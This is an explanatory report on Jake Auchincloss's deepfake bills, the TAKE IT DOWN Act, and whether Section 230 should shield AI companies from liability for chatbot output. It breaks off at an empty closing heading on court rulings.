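# Jake Auchincloss on deepfake liability, Section 230 and AI

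## Who is Jake Auchincloss, and what does Section 230 protect?

Jake Auchincloss is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Massachusetts. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects websites and apps from liability for what other people post on them. Auchincloss wants online platforms to lose this protection if they fail to act against intimate deepfakes, which are realistic nude or sexual images of real people made or altered with software. He also argues that AI companies should not have this protection for what their systems produce.

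### Career and offices

Auchincloss grew up in Newton, a suburb of Boston, and joined the Marine Corps after graduating from Harvard in 2010. He commanded infantry in Helmand Province, Afghanistan, in 2012, and in 2014 he led a reconnaissance unit in Panama that helped train local forces in drug interdiction. He left active duty in 2015 and is now a major in the reserve. He won a seat on Newton's city council in 2015 and served until 2021. During those years he also earned an MBA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked as a product manager at a cybersecurity startup, and was a senior manager at Solaria Labs, the innovation arm of the insurer Liberty Mutual.

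Auchincloss won an open House seat in 2020 and took office in January 2021. In 2026 he beat a primary challenger, the AI researcher Jason Poulos, with 73 percent of the vote. On November 3 he won re-election against the Republican Tom Stalcup, 66.5 percent to 33.1 percent.

Auchincloss's most relevant post is his seat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles telecommunications and internet legislation and is where a bill to amend Section 230 would normally begin in the House. The new Congress makes its own committee assignments in January 2027. He also belongs to the Kids Online Safety Caucus, a group of members with no formal power over bills. He has served on the House select committee on China, and he co-sponsored the bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. Outside the House, he is the first chairman of Majority Democrats, a group of Democratic elected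 officials that launched in 2025.

His best-known moment on AI came on January 25, 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he read a one-minute House floor speech that the chatbot had written. It is thought to be the first AI-written speech in Congress. The speech was about a proposed AI research center that the United States and Israel would run together. Auchincloss said he wanted to start a debate about AI among his colleagues and avoid a repeat of social media, which had grown faster than Congress could react. Section 230 is a large part of that comparison because social media companies developed under it.

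### Hosting a post and writing one

The operative part of Section 230 is one sentence, subsection (c)(1), which bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". This report calls that protection the liability shield. An "interactive computer service" is roughly any website, app or network. The definition in the U.S. Code's *47 USCS § 230* covers any service that gives many users access to a server, including systems run by libraries and schools.

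Section 230 shields a platform only from liability for information provided by "another" information content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. A platform can meet that definition too, in which case the material is its own and the shield does not apply. The words "in part" also mean that two parties can both be responsible for a single piece of content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021) makes the same distinction, explaining that the law generally protects a service from liability for what a third party provided, but not for what the service developed itself.

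Suppose a diner falsely writes on a restaurant-review site that a named chef bribed the health inspector. The chef can sue the diner for defamation, but she cannot win damages from the site, because Section 230 bars claims that treat the site as the publisher of the diner's words. If a newspaper had printed the same accusation as a letter to the editor, she could have sued the newspaper. If one of the site's employees had written the accusation in the site's own guide to local restaurants, the site would be the information content provider, and she could sue it too.

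Most real disputes fall somewhere between these two. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen set out the working test in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Judges consider each claim separately and ask whether it would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content. If the legal duty would force a platform to monitor third-party posts to avoid liability, Section 230 blocks the claim. So the chef's claim would still fail if she called it negligence and argued that the site should have screened its reviews. Ordinary editing doesn't make the site an author either. The court's precedents protect decisions to edit, remove or post material that comes entirely from other people.

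So a platform can generally keep its Section 230 immunity even if it does nothing after the person harmed complains. Auchincloss's deepfake bills target this feature of the law.

Section 230 is also narrower than its reputation in one respect, because it is only a defense against legal claims. If Congress repealed it, the chef would still need a cause of action (a legal ground to sue) and would still have to prove her case against the site.

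Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to court rulings against service providers that voluntarily removed some offensive posts. As Nguyen recounts, courts had held these providers liable for the posts they missed, so a company was safer if it moderated nothing. Subsection (c)(1) removed that liability. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects services when they take down material they consider objectionable.

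Subsection (e) lists the exceptions, of which the Congressional Research Service's shorter *Section 230* overview counts five:

- Federal criminal law. A defendant in a federal prosecution cannot invoke Section 230. Most courts that have considered the point still apply the shield to private lawsuits that rest on a violation of a criminal statute.
- Intellectual property law.
- State law that is consistent with Section 230. State law that conflicts with it gives way, which lawyers call preemption.
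- Federal and state laws on the privacy of communications.
- Sex trafficking, for certain federal civil suits and state prosecutions.

Congress did not write any of Section 230's five exceptions for intimate images, real or forged. A person whose classmate posts a fake nude of her can sue the classmate, but Section 230(c)(1) generally blocks an ordinary state-law claim against the platform for leaving the picture up.

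### Where the law stands

Judges disagree about how to treat a platform that not only hosts posts but also chooses what each user sees. On April 28, 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Judges Nelson and Berzon (2026) agreed with a third judge, William Fletcher, that Section 230 barred a class action over violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The plaintiffs alleged that anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook had incited attacks on their villages, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had designed the service to encourage such posts.

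The three judges ruled unanimously, but Berzon, joined by Fletcher, wrote that without binding precedent she would have let the claims proceed, because in her view using algorithms to recommend content and contacts is not part of a publisher's role. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reported that Nelson also urged his colleagues to revisit the court's case law. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, noted that Berzon had pointed to a conflict with the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, which read Section 230's protection more narrowly in *Anderson v. TikTok*. They thought the concurrences might invite Supreme Court review. The plaintiffs first asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing before eleven judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*.

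The August decision, *California v. Meta*, concerned timing and did not change the scope of Section 230's protection. It arose from thousands of lawsuits that the federal courts have grouped before one trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in northern California. Individuals, school districts and state attorneys general allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, fail to verify ages and do too little about harmful content. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230. She held that the law blocked some of the claims about platform features and let others go ahead. Meta appealed immediately, without her permission.

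Federal procedure normally gives each side one appeal, at the end of the case. The collateral order doctrine is a narrow exception for rulings that settle a question conclusively, when the question is separate from the merits and an appeal after final judgment would come too late to help. A right not to stand trial meets that last condition, since a trial destroys it. Qualified immunity gives government officials such a right for some of their official acts. An ordinary defense does not meet the condition, because an appeals court can still overturn the verdict.

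On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the appeals because it read Section 230 as a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. It also found the other two conditions unmet, because Gonzalez Rogers had said she was willing to reconsider the defense later, and because deciding whether it applies requires examining what the plaintiffs say the company did.

Meta's main textual argument came from subsection (e)(3), which says "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under a conflicting state law. Meta reasoned that if the first half meant only that the platform would not be liable in the end, the second half would add nothing. Nguyen replied that "cause of action" might cover suits for court orders rather than damages, that "liability" might cover orders from state agencies, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. She added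 that the sentence was missing from the original House text and came in later, among changes that the conference report called "minor modifications", a description that would not fit a new right to avoid trial.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) disputes that history. It relies on Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book about the law and reads the added sentence as a deliberate clarification that Congress meant to preempt litigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that Nguyen's opinion never addresses a key passage in a case it cites several times. In that 2008 case, about the flatmate-matching site Roommates.com, a larger bench of the same court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles" and not merely from losing them.

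Even so, the panel seems right about precedent in the strict sense. No earlier Ninth Circuit decision had settled whether a platform may appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection, as Techdirt concedes. The only other appeals court to decide the question directly, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, gave the same answer as the panel. The critics have a stronger argument about money.

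A platform that convinces the trial judge at the outset that the shield applies still gets the suit dismissed then. The Ninth Circuit has continued to uphold such dismissals. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reported one in a Canadian news site's suit over its canceled Facebook account. The change hurts a platform that fails to convince the trial judge and thinks the judge was wrong. It must now pay for discovery, in which each side demands documents and testimony from the other, then for further motions and perhaps a full trial, before an appeals court will consider whether the shield applied. It can request permission for an early appeal, but the trial judge has to agree, and Gonzalez Rogers had already refused Meta permission to appeal an earlier ruling in the same litigation.

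According to Techdirt, Roommates.com lost its Section 230 argument over one feature in 2008, then spent four more years and millions of dollars on litigation before winning. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the 2008 opinion, had warned in it of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Meta can afford many such lawsuits, but EFF worries more about community message boards and small internet providers, which may find it cheaper to delete a lawful post than to defend it for years. That prediction is plausible, but the ruling is four months old, so there has been little time to test it.

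Early appeals also burden the other side. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief in the case, explains that without the usual rule, a party could appeal every decision at every stage and prolong the case and its expense indefinitely. Meta had asked the court to halt the first trial while its appeal was pending. That request failed along with the appeal, and The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that jury selection in Oakland would go ahead that week.

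The decision binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where many of the largest platforms have their headquarters. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbors, has taken the opposite view, describing the shield as a protection that a company effectively loses once a case wrongly goes to trial. The Supreme Court may have to settle some of this. In August Meta asked it to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue similar addiction claims, as MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported. Congress could also rewrite the statute, and some members would like to. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) covered a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on March 18, in the law's thirtieth year, on whether and how to change Section 230.

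## What would his two deepfake bills change?

Auchincloss has introduced two bills that would keep Section 230 but protect a platform from liability only while it ran certain processes against intimate deepfakes, other intimate images shared without consent, and cyberstalking. Neither bill has become law. In 2025, between the two bills, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms a deadline for removing intimate images and does not change Section 230.

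### The 2024 bill

The *Intimate Privacy Protection Act* (2024), which Auchincloss introduced on July 30, 2024 with Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, would rewrite subsection (c)(1). The shield would apply only to a provider that is implementing "a reasonable process" against cyberstalking, intimate privacy violations and digital forgeries. The bill calls this a duty of care, and the process must include at least:

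- steps to prevent these harms "to the extent practicable"
- a clear and accessible way to report them
- an investigation of each report
- removal, within 24 hours, of material the provider "knows, or has reason to know" is one of these harms
- logs that preserve the data needed for legal proceedings, with a ban on using that data for anything else
- removal or blocking of content that a court has found unlawful
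- any other process that "the Commission" considers necessary

The 24-hour deadline doesn't depend on a complaint. A platform could have reason to know about a gallery of a named actress labeled "deepfake nudes" even if nobody had reported it.

The bill also covers much more than sexual images. It defines a "digital forgery" as any audiovisual material that is virtually indistinguishable from a real record of someone's speech, conduct or appearance and is reasonably likely to cause harm. A convincing fake recording of a senator taking a bribe would qualify. The definition has no exception for satire or news reporting. Auchincloss intended this breadth. His office's *Auchincloss Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tackle Rise in Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024) presented the bill partly as a response to AI misinformation and to harm to "our democracy".

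The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, in consultation with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The last duty refers to "the Commission" without saying which one, and the clause would sit inside the Communications Act, where that term normally means the FCC. The bill never left committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

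### What Congress enacted instead

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2 (Deseret News, 2025), and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Its two main changes, according to the Congressional Research Service, were new crimes for people who publish intimate images and new duties for platforms.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, real or forged, in certain circumstances. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish such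 an image is also a crime.

Platforms had a year to prepare, and since May 19, 2026, the person shown in an image, or someone she authorizes, has been able to send a signed removal request. The request must locate the image, state in good faith that she did not consent to it, and give contact details. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces these duties, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

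The FTC moved quickly at first. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies on May 11 to remind them of the deadline. The FTC (2026) opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, on the day enforcement began. A day later it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them that they appeared to have no process for removal requests and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Orrick noted that the letters made no formal finding.

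Federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York announced the arrest of two people under the Act. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### How the 2025 bill builds on that law

Auchincloss introduced the *Deepfake Liability Act* with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on December 1, 2025. It brings back the conditional shield and borrows the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure, which gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove content. To keep the shield, a platform would have to follow that procedure, try to prevent abuse, log data, obey court rulings on unlawful content and adopt any further process "the Commission" requires.

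| | 2024 bill | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Deepfake Liability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries covered | Any realistic audiovisual fake likely to cause harm | Intimate images | Intimate images |
| Cyberstalking | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Removal deadline | 24 hours, once the platform knows or has reason to know | 48 hours from a valid request | 48 hours from a valid request |
| Risk to the platform | Loss of the shield | FTC penalties | FTC penalties and loss of the shield |

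The sponsors' press release describes a stricter bill than the one they introduced. *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025), from Auchincloss's office, lists a process for investigating reports and another for removing content that a provider "knows or has reason to know" is abusive. The text of the Deepfake Liability Act omits both processes, which were in the 2024 bill, but the agency could add them by rule.

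The new bill covers only sexually explicit forgeries, so it would not apply to the fake recording of the senator. It would, however, bring cyberstalking into the federal removal procedure for the first time. The bill defines cyberstalking as a deliberate course of conduct, directed at a specific person, that causes her substantial emotional distress or fear of bodily harm and would do the same to a reasonable person. The 2024 bill required that effect on either the victim or a reasonable person, not both, and did not require the conduct to be deliberate. Even with the tighter definition, this is a large extension, because a victim could demand the removal of written posts as well as pictures.

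The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duties apply mainly to services whose primary business is hosting what users post. The Deepfake Liability Act would extend them to any website or app open to the public, including a shop with customer reviews, but would exempt messaging and data storage services. But a messaging app still counts as an interactive computer service, so it would apparently have to run the removal process to keep its Section 230 shield, even though it would be exempt from the removal duty. The bill would also end the FTC's special power to enforce the removal rules against nonprofits, although nonprofits would still need the removal process to keep the shield.

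Finally, the bill would delete an exception from each of the two publishing offenses in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The exceptions protect anyone who "possesses or publishes" an intimate image, real or forged, of himself or herself. A man who posts an intimate video of himself with a former partner could argue that the exception covers him because he appears in it. The deletion is probably meant to close that loophole.

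If the exception were deleted, a 17-year-old who published an intimate picture of herself could fall within the offense involving minors. That offense has no consent element and requires only an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse anyone's sexual desire. An adult who posts her own picture has consented to it, and she would normally not meet the other elements of the offense involving adults anyway. Congress could avoid the problem for teenagers by keeping the exception for images that show nobody else.

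### Which claims would lose the shield?

Suppose the restaurant-review site has no process for intimate deepfakes because nobody has ever posted one there. A diner falsely claims on the site that the chef bribed an inspector. Could the chef now sue the site for defamation?

Under the wording of either bill, she could. Both would move the entire current shield into a new subparagraph (A) that "only applies" to a provider that is implementing the required process. Nothing in that wording limits the loss of the shield to claims about deepfakes or stalking. Congress has written a narrower rule before, in Section 230's sex-trafficking exception, which names the particular suits and prosecutions it allows.

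The broad reading of the condition is the better one because it matches the plain text, and the body of the 2025 press release says that the bill "conditions the applicability" of the shield on the duty of care. A judge could still read the condition more narrowly, since its heading mentions only cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations, and the release's title is about carving out bots and deepfakes. A court might also prefer a narrower reading if the broad one raised First Amendment problems.

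That would affect many lawsuits that have nothing to do with deepfakes. Anyone suing a platform over a user's post would have a reason to argue that its deepfake process was not "reasonable". Reasonableness is a question of fact, which a judge often can't settle at the outset. Since the August ruling against Meta, a platform in the Ninth Circuit that lost the argument before trial would usually have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Auchincloss wants deepfakes to be "a CEO-level problem" for trillion-dollar companies, and the threat of losing Section 230 protection altogether would probably achieve that. But neither bill has a size threshold, so a hobbyist forum would face the same threat.

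Ordinary users who repost other people's material would keep their Section 230 protection, because the condition applies only to providers. Subsection (c)(2), which protects decisions to take material down, would stay as it is.

### A student reports a forged nude

Suppose a classmate makes a realistic nude of a 19-year-old college student and posts it on a social network. The student sends a valid removal request at 9 a.m. on Monday, but the picture is still up at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

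Under current law, the platform is a day late. She can report it to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises once 48 hours have passed. The FTC may seek a penalty, but the money would go to the Treasury, not her, and she can't force the agency to act. If she sues the platform under state law for leaving the picture up, Section 230 will generally block the claim. She has better options against the classmate. She can sue him under state law, and prosecutors can charge him under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If a court convicts him under that act, it must order restitution.

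Under the 2024 bill, the platform would have been two days late, because it had 24 hours to act once her report told it about the image. But the bill creates no penalty for a late removal. "Duty of care" usually means a duty whose breach lets the injured person sue, but in this bill it is a condition for keeping a defense. The student would have to show that the platform was not implementing a reasonable process at all. Three days of silence is evidence of that, but a company that handles thousands of other reports on time would reply that it had a reasonable process and made one mistake. If the judge agreed with the company, the platform would keep its defense and she would get nothing from it. If the judge agreed with her, she would still have to prove a claim such as negligence or invasion of privacy under her state's law.

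Under the Deepfake Liability Act, she could still complain to the FTC and could also make the same argument about the shield. The bill would therefore help her most against a platform that routinely ignores reports, and much less against one that normally complies but failed in her case. If the classmate had shared the picture only through a messaging service, she could be worse off than she is today, because the bill would exempt such services from a takedown duty that, in Orrick's view, enforcers probably think already applies to them.

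### The case for the bills

Both press releases open with the claim that 98 percent of online deepfake imagery is pornographic and that 99 percent of that targets women. Neither cites a study, but the numbers match those in *State of Deepfakes*, a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a website about security products, which appears to be the original source. That report counted only deepfake videos and predates much of the spread of cheap image generators, so the 98 percent figure is weak evidence of the share of all deepfakes that are pornographic in 2026. The sponsors don't need an exact figure, since the share doesn't change the harm to each victim.

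The endorsers' main argument is about incentives. Danielle Citron, a law professor and vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, points out in both releases that nearly every industry has basic duties to prevent foreseeable harm. Section 230 lets platforms escape them. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, compared the duty to the one schools owe their students. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued more narrowly in the 2024 release that platforms should not have immunity when they knowingly enable these harms. Omny Miranda Martone, who founded the Sexual Violence Prevention Association and has been a target of deepfake pornography, said the bill would push companies to prevent it.

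The TAKE IT DOWN Act has answered part of this case by giving platforms a federal deadline for removing reported images. The remaining argument is that removal by a deadline comes too late. A copy can reach a whole school in two days, and removing it from one site doesn't remove it from people's phones. The prevention duty in Auchincloss's bills would address this by requiring platforms to try to stop such images before a victim has to report them.

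### Objections, and what the text does about them

Critics of takedown laws worry most that platforms will remove lawful speech. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers (2025) accepts that intimate-image abuse is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". She was writing about the enacted law, but her objection applies with more force to the Deepfake Liability Act, which uses the same procedure. Under the bill, a platform that wrongly keeps a picture up risks a federal penalty and the loss of its Section 230 protection. Deleting the picture within the 48-hour deadline is the safe choice, because the bill keeps the TAKE IT DOWN Act's protection from liability for good-faith removals, even mistaken ones.

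The bill contains limits that the present removal procedure lacks. The material must not involve a matter of public concern, its publication must cause real distress, and a person can't demand the removal of something she voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. These limits would protect a news photograph or a commercial film if the platform applied them correctly. But the written request doesn't have to address most of them, so a moderator would often have to guess whether they apply. The bill also doesn't give the person who posted the material a way to contest its removal.

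A moderator can recognize an intimate picture, but cyberstalking is harder to judge because it is a course of conduct. A single post may look innocent or cruel depending on a history the moderator can't see. If a woman posts several warnings about an abusive former boyfriend, he may be truly distressed and could report the posts as stalking. The platform would then have two days to decide whether her warnings are a matter of public concern.

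To deter false reports, the bill requires the person making a request to swear under penalty of perjury that he or she is the one depicted or targeted, or acts for that person. The penalty applies only to that claim, not to the accompanying statement that the request is accurate. This would deter strangers who impersonate a victim, but the former boyfriend could sign truthfully because the posts are about him.

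The duty to prevent abuse is vague in both bills. "Reasonable" and "to the extent practicable" could mean anything from a rule in the terms of service to a scan of every upload. Platforms can already match new uploads against digital fingerprints of images that victims have reported, and Orrick advises its clients to consider such tools. But this matching misses forgeries that nobody has reported, and software can't determine whether the person in a picture consented. FTC rules could settle what counts as enough, but the agency would have 180 days to write them, while the bill would apply to material posted from the day it became law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, gave platforms a year to comply.

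If the classmate had posted from an anonymous account, the student might need the data logged by the platform to find out whom to sue. But logging also creates a privacy risk for everyone else, especially on services that now keep little data. Both bills forbid any use or transfer of the preserved data outside legal proceedings about these harms, a meaningful safeguard that rules out advertising. They don't limit how long a platform must keep the data or specify what it must collect.

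Both bills end with a clause that rules out any reading that would infringe First Amendment rights. The clause may help a judge choose between two interpretations, but it is of little use to a moderator working to a deadline.

### Where the bills stand

The Deepfake Liability Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it began, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Deepfake Liability Act*. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Two better-known deepfake bills have advanced further but face the same deadline.

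The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate on January 13, 2026. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), it would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without her consent. She could sue for $150,000 or more and would have ten years to do so. The student could use it against her classmate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, prefers this approach because it targets the people who make and spread the images instead of the platforms. The two approaches could also work together. If a platform lost its immunity under Auchincloss's bill, a victim might sue it under the DEFIANCE Act, arguing that it knowingly shared an image by leaving it up after she reported it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to an earlier version, saying it could bring a flood of lawsuits against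 platforms acting in good faith. The House has not voted on the bill. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported.

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and likeness, so it would cover fake songs and advertisements as well as sexual images. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026. It has some speech protections that Auchincloss's bills lack: exemptions for parody, news and documentaries, and an appeal procedure for people who think a platform removed their work by mistake. Even so, Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported free-speech concerns from senators in both parties. NetChoice, a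 technology industry group, said the bill would push platforms to remove lawful content and called the appeal procedure unworkable.

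## Should AI companies be protected by Section 230?

Auchincloss thinks they should not. He has made the case in short remarks, mainly in the press release for the Deepfake Liability Act and at a Harvard forum in January 2026. Put together, they amount to this:

1. People can sue journalists over what they publish.
2. A chatbot's answer is the work of the company that runs the chatbot, just as an article is the work of a newspaper.
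3. AI should not have "special privileges & immunities that journalists don't get".
4. So people should be able to sue an AI company over what its system produces.
5. Congress should act now, because on social media it was "left in the dust".

Both quotations come from the release that Auchincloss's office published. He leaves the second step unstated, but the argument fails without it.

At the Harvard Kennedy School forum on January 28 with Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, Auchincloss said that a bot that gives the kind of medical advice a doctor would give "should be able to be sued like a doctor can be sued", according to the school. Deseret News (2026) reported that he wanted to regulate outcomes rather than "technologies themselves", because AI changes every three months and Congress can't keep up. Liability fits that aim, since a court can apply an old rule about harm to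 a new product. He also wants Congress to make technology companies legally responsible when AI deepfakes spread, according to The Harvard Gazette's *A start in bridging divisiveness* (2026). That demand is separate from liability for a bot's advice, because a company can spread a deepfake it did not make.

Section 230 already treats journalists and technology companies alike. It protects a newspaper from liability for readers' comments on its website but not for its own articles, and the same rule applies to Facebook. AI companies would have a special privilege only if courts treated a chatbot's answer as somebody else's words, so the argument depends mostly on whether courts would do that.

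His comparisons to a journalist and a doctor also lead to different amounts of liability, and an AI company would much prefer to be treated like the journalist. A public figure who sues a journalist for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the journalist knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A patient who sues a doctor generally has to prove only that the treatment fell below the professional standard and caused an injury.

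### Who "uses" a generative model?

Auchincloss's argument depends on a parenthetical in the Deepfake Liability Act, which would add "(including through solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model)" after the words "creation or development" in Section 230's definition of an information content provider. The bill doesn't define "generative model" or specify whose use counts.

The person who types the prompt is the most obvious user of a model, but a company that runs a chatbot also uses it, since the company operates the model on its own servers to produce each answer. A company could argue that only the customer "uses" the model. That reading looks weak because Section 230 allows several parties to be responsible for the same content, and Congress could rule it out by naming services that operate a model.

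A platform that builds a chatbot into its site would be in the same position as the chatbot company. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses X, where users ask the built-in chatbot Grok whether viral videos are real. Under the bill, X would be a host for the video and a content provider for Grok's reply, though both appear in the same thread.

The clause is hardest to apply to a developer that only releases a model for others to download, because whoever runs the downloaded copy, rather than the developer, is using it. A plaintiff would have to argue that the developer was partly responsible for the output in some other way.

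### An app, a chatbot and a feed

A nudification app is the easiest case. Its operator runs the model that makes the fake nude, so the operator would be a content provider under the bill. It probably is one under current law too, so the bill would mostly spare victims from having to argue the point. In the Roommates.com case, the Ninth Circuit said that a site stays immune if it doesn't encourage illegal content or require users to supply it, and an app built to undress people in photographs is unlikely to fit that description.

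Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the chef from the restaurant-review example, and it replies that she bribed a health inspector, an accusation nobody has made. The company ran the model, so it would be a content provider and could not use Section 230 as a defense against her defamation claim. If the customer had asked for a post accusing her of bribery, he would also be partly responsible, but the company would still not be protected.

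The bill's generative-model wording doesn't cover recommendation algorithms, which the bill never mentions. A feed selects posts that users have written. Even if a platform ranked those posts with a language model, the model would not have created them.

A plaintiff might still rely on the word "encouragement", arguing that a feed that rewards furious posts encourages people to write them. Danielle Citron, the law professor who endorsed both bills, says in the release that the wording would correct an "overbroad judicial interpretation" that lets platforms solicit or encourage activity without accountability.

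But the bill doesn't limit the new words to soliciting or encouraging *unlawful* content. A restaurant site that invites diners to write reviews is soliciting reviews, and nearly every social network encourages users to post. The clause, read literally, could make the review site a content provider for a diner's false accusation, even if the site had a perfect process for handling deepfakes. A judge might avoid that result by stressing that the site must still be "responsible" for the content. Even so, these two words could expose platforms to more lawsuits than the reference to AI would. Adding "of unlawful content" would reduce that risk.

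The press release says the bill would clarify that "AI-generated content is not covered by Section 230 protections", but the bill's text changes who counts as a creator rather than removing protection from a type of content. If a classmate makes a forged nude with an app and posts it on a social network that had no part in making it, he and the app's operator are content providers. The network is hosting another person's content, so it keeps its protection for the picture if it meets the bill's separate duty of care. For most deepfakes that users upload to social media, the duty of care therefore matters more than the AI clause.

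### Does the present law already exclude AI output?

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman from California who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Senator Ron Wyden, his co-author, has suggested the same. Their later opinions don't bind a court, but the wording of the law supports them.

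Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the textual argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he argued that a user supplies a prompt, but the company chose the training data, fine-tuned the model and set the terms on which it runs. He concluded that the company is responsible "in significant measure" for the answer, which is therefore not information from "another" provider. Carson accepts that a platform may keep its protection when it only hosts posts that users made with AI.

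Carson still wants Congress to legislate, because courts have stretched Section 230 before. Before 1996, a distributor such as a bookseller could be liable if it knew about harmful material and did nothing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected online services even after someone had told them about the material. Carson thinks another early ruling like it could take a generation to undo. This risk is the best reason for Auchincloss's clause, even if Section 230 as written already supports his position.

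Jess Miers, the law professor who criticized the TAKE IT DOWN Act, made the fullest case for protection in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, so the user is the content provider and the chatbot is a neutral tool, like the blank comments box on Roommates.com. She also compared it to a search engine. The Sixth Circuit had protected Google's automatic snippets, the short extracts under each search result, because they came entirely from other people's pages. Other courts had protected autocomplete suggestions.

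The comparison with snippets works only when the chatbot is copying. A snippet repeats words that somebody published, but the bribery accusation against the chef did not exist until the chatbot wrote it. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google over chatbot statements, made this argument in the Daily Journal in February 2026. The lawyer also cited the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people speak by rearranging words they have encountered, too, and are still liable for libel. In a comment under her own article, Miers conceded that the remixing argument wasn't her strongest, and relied more on the user's prompt. But a person who asks an innocent question about a chef has not supplied the false accusation in the answer.

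Miers has since changed her view of the law. She told Reason that AI companies are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots write, which puts them outside Section 230. She now thinks AI companies will eventually need a new immunity designed for AI, because they share authorship with users. She finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them.

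Reason, a libertarian magazine, would let courts work out such distinctions. It opposes a blanket exclusion, such as the one Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023, because some companies, especially small ones, would judge the legal risk too great and withhold useful tools. Miers argued in 2023 that a malicious user could trick a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it.

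This objection is partly wrong, because a company that loses one defense can still win its case. If a customer defeated its safeguards, the company could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. But the cost of making that argument is a concern, especially for a two-person startup.

When Section 230 protects a website, the victim can usually still sue the person who wrote the post. But when a chatbot makes up a false claim, there may be no human author to sue. Reason quotes Volokh as saying that broad immunity for the company would therefore "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". The case for protecting neutral tools doesn't solve this problem, at least where the user asked an innocent question.

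### What the courts have done

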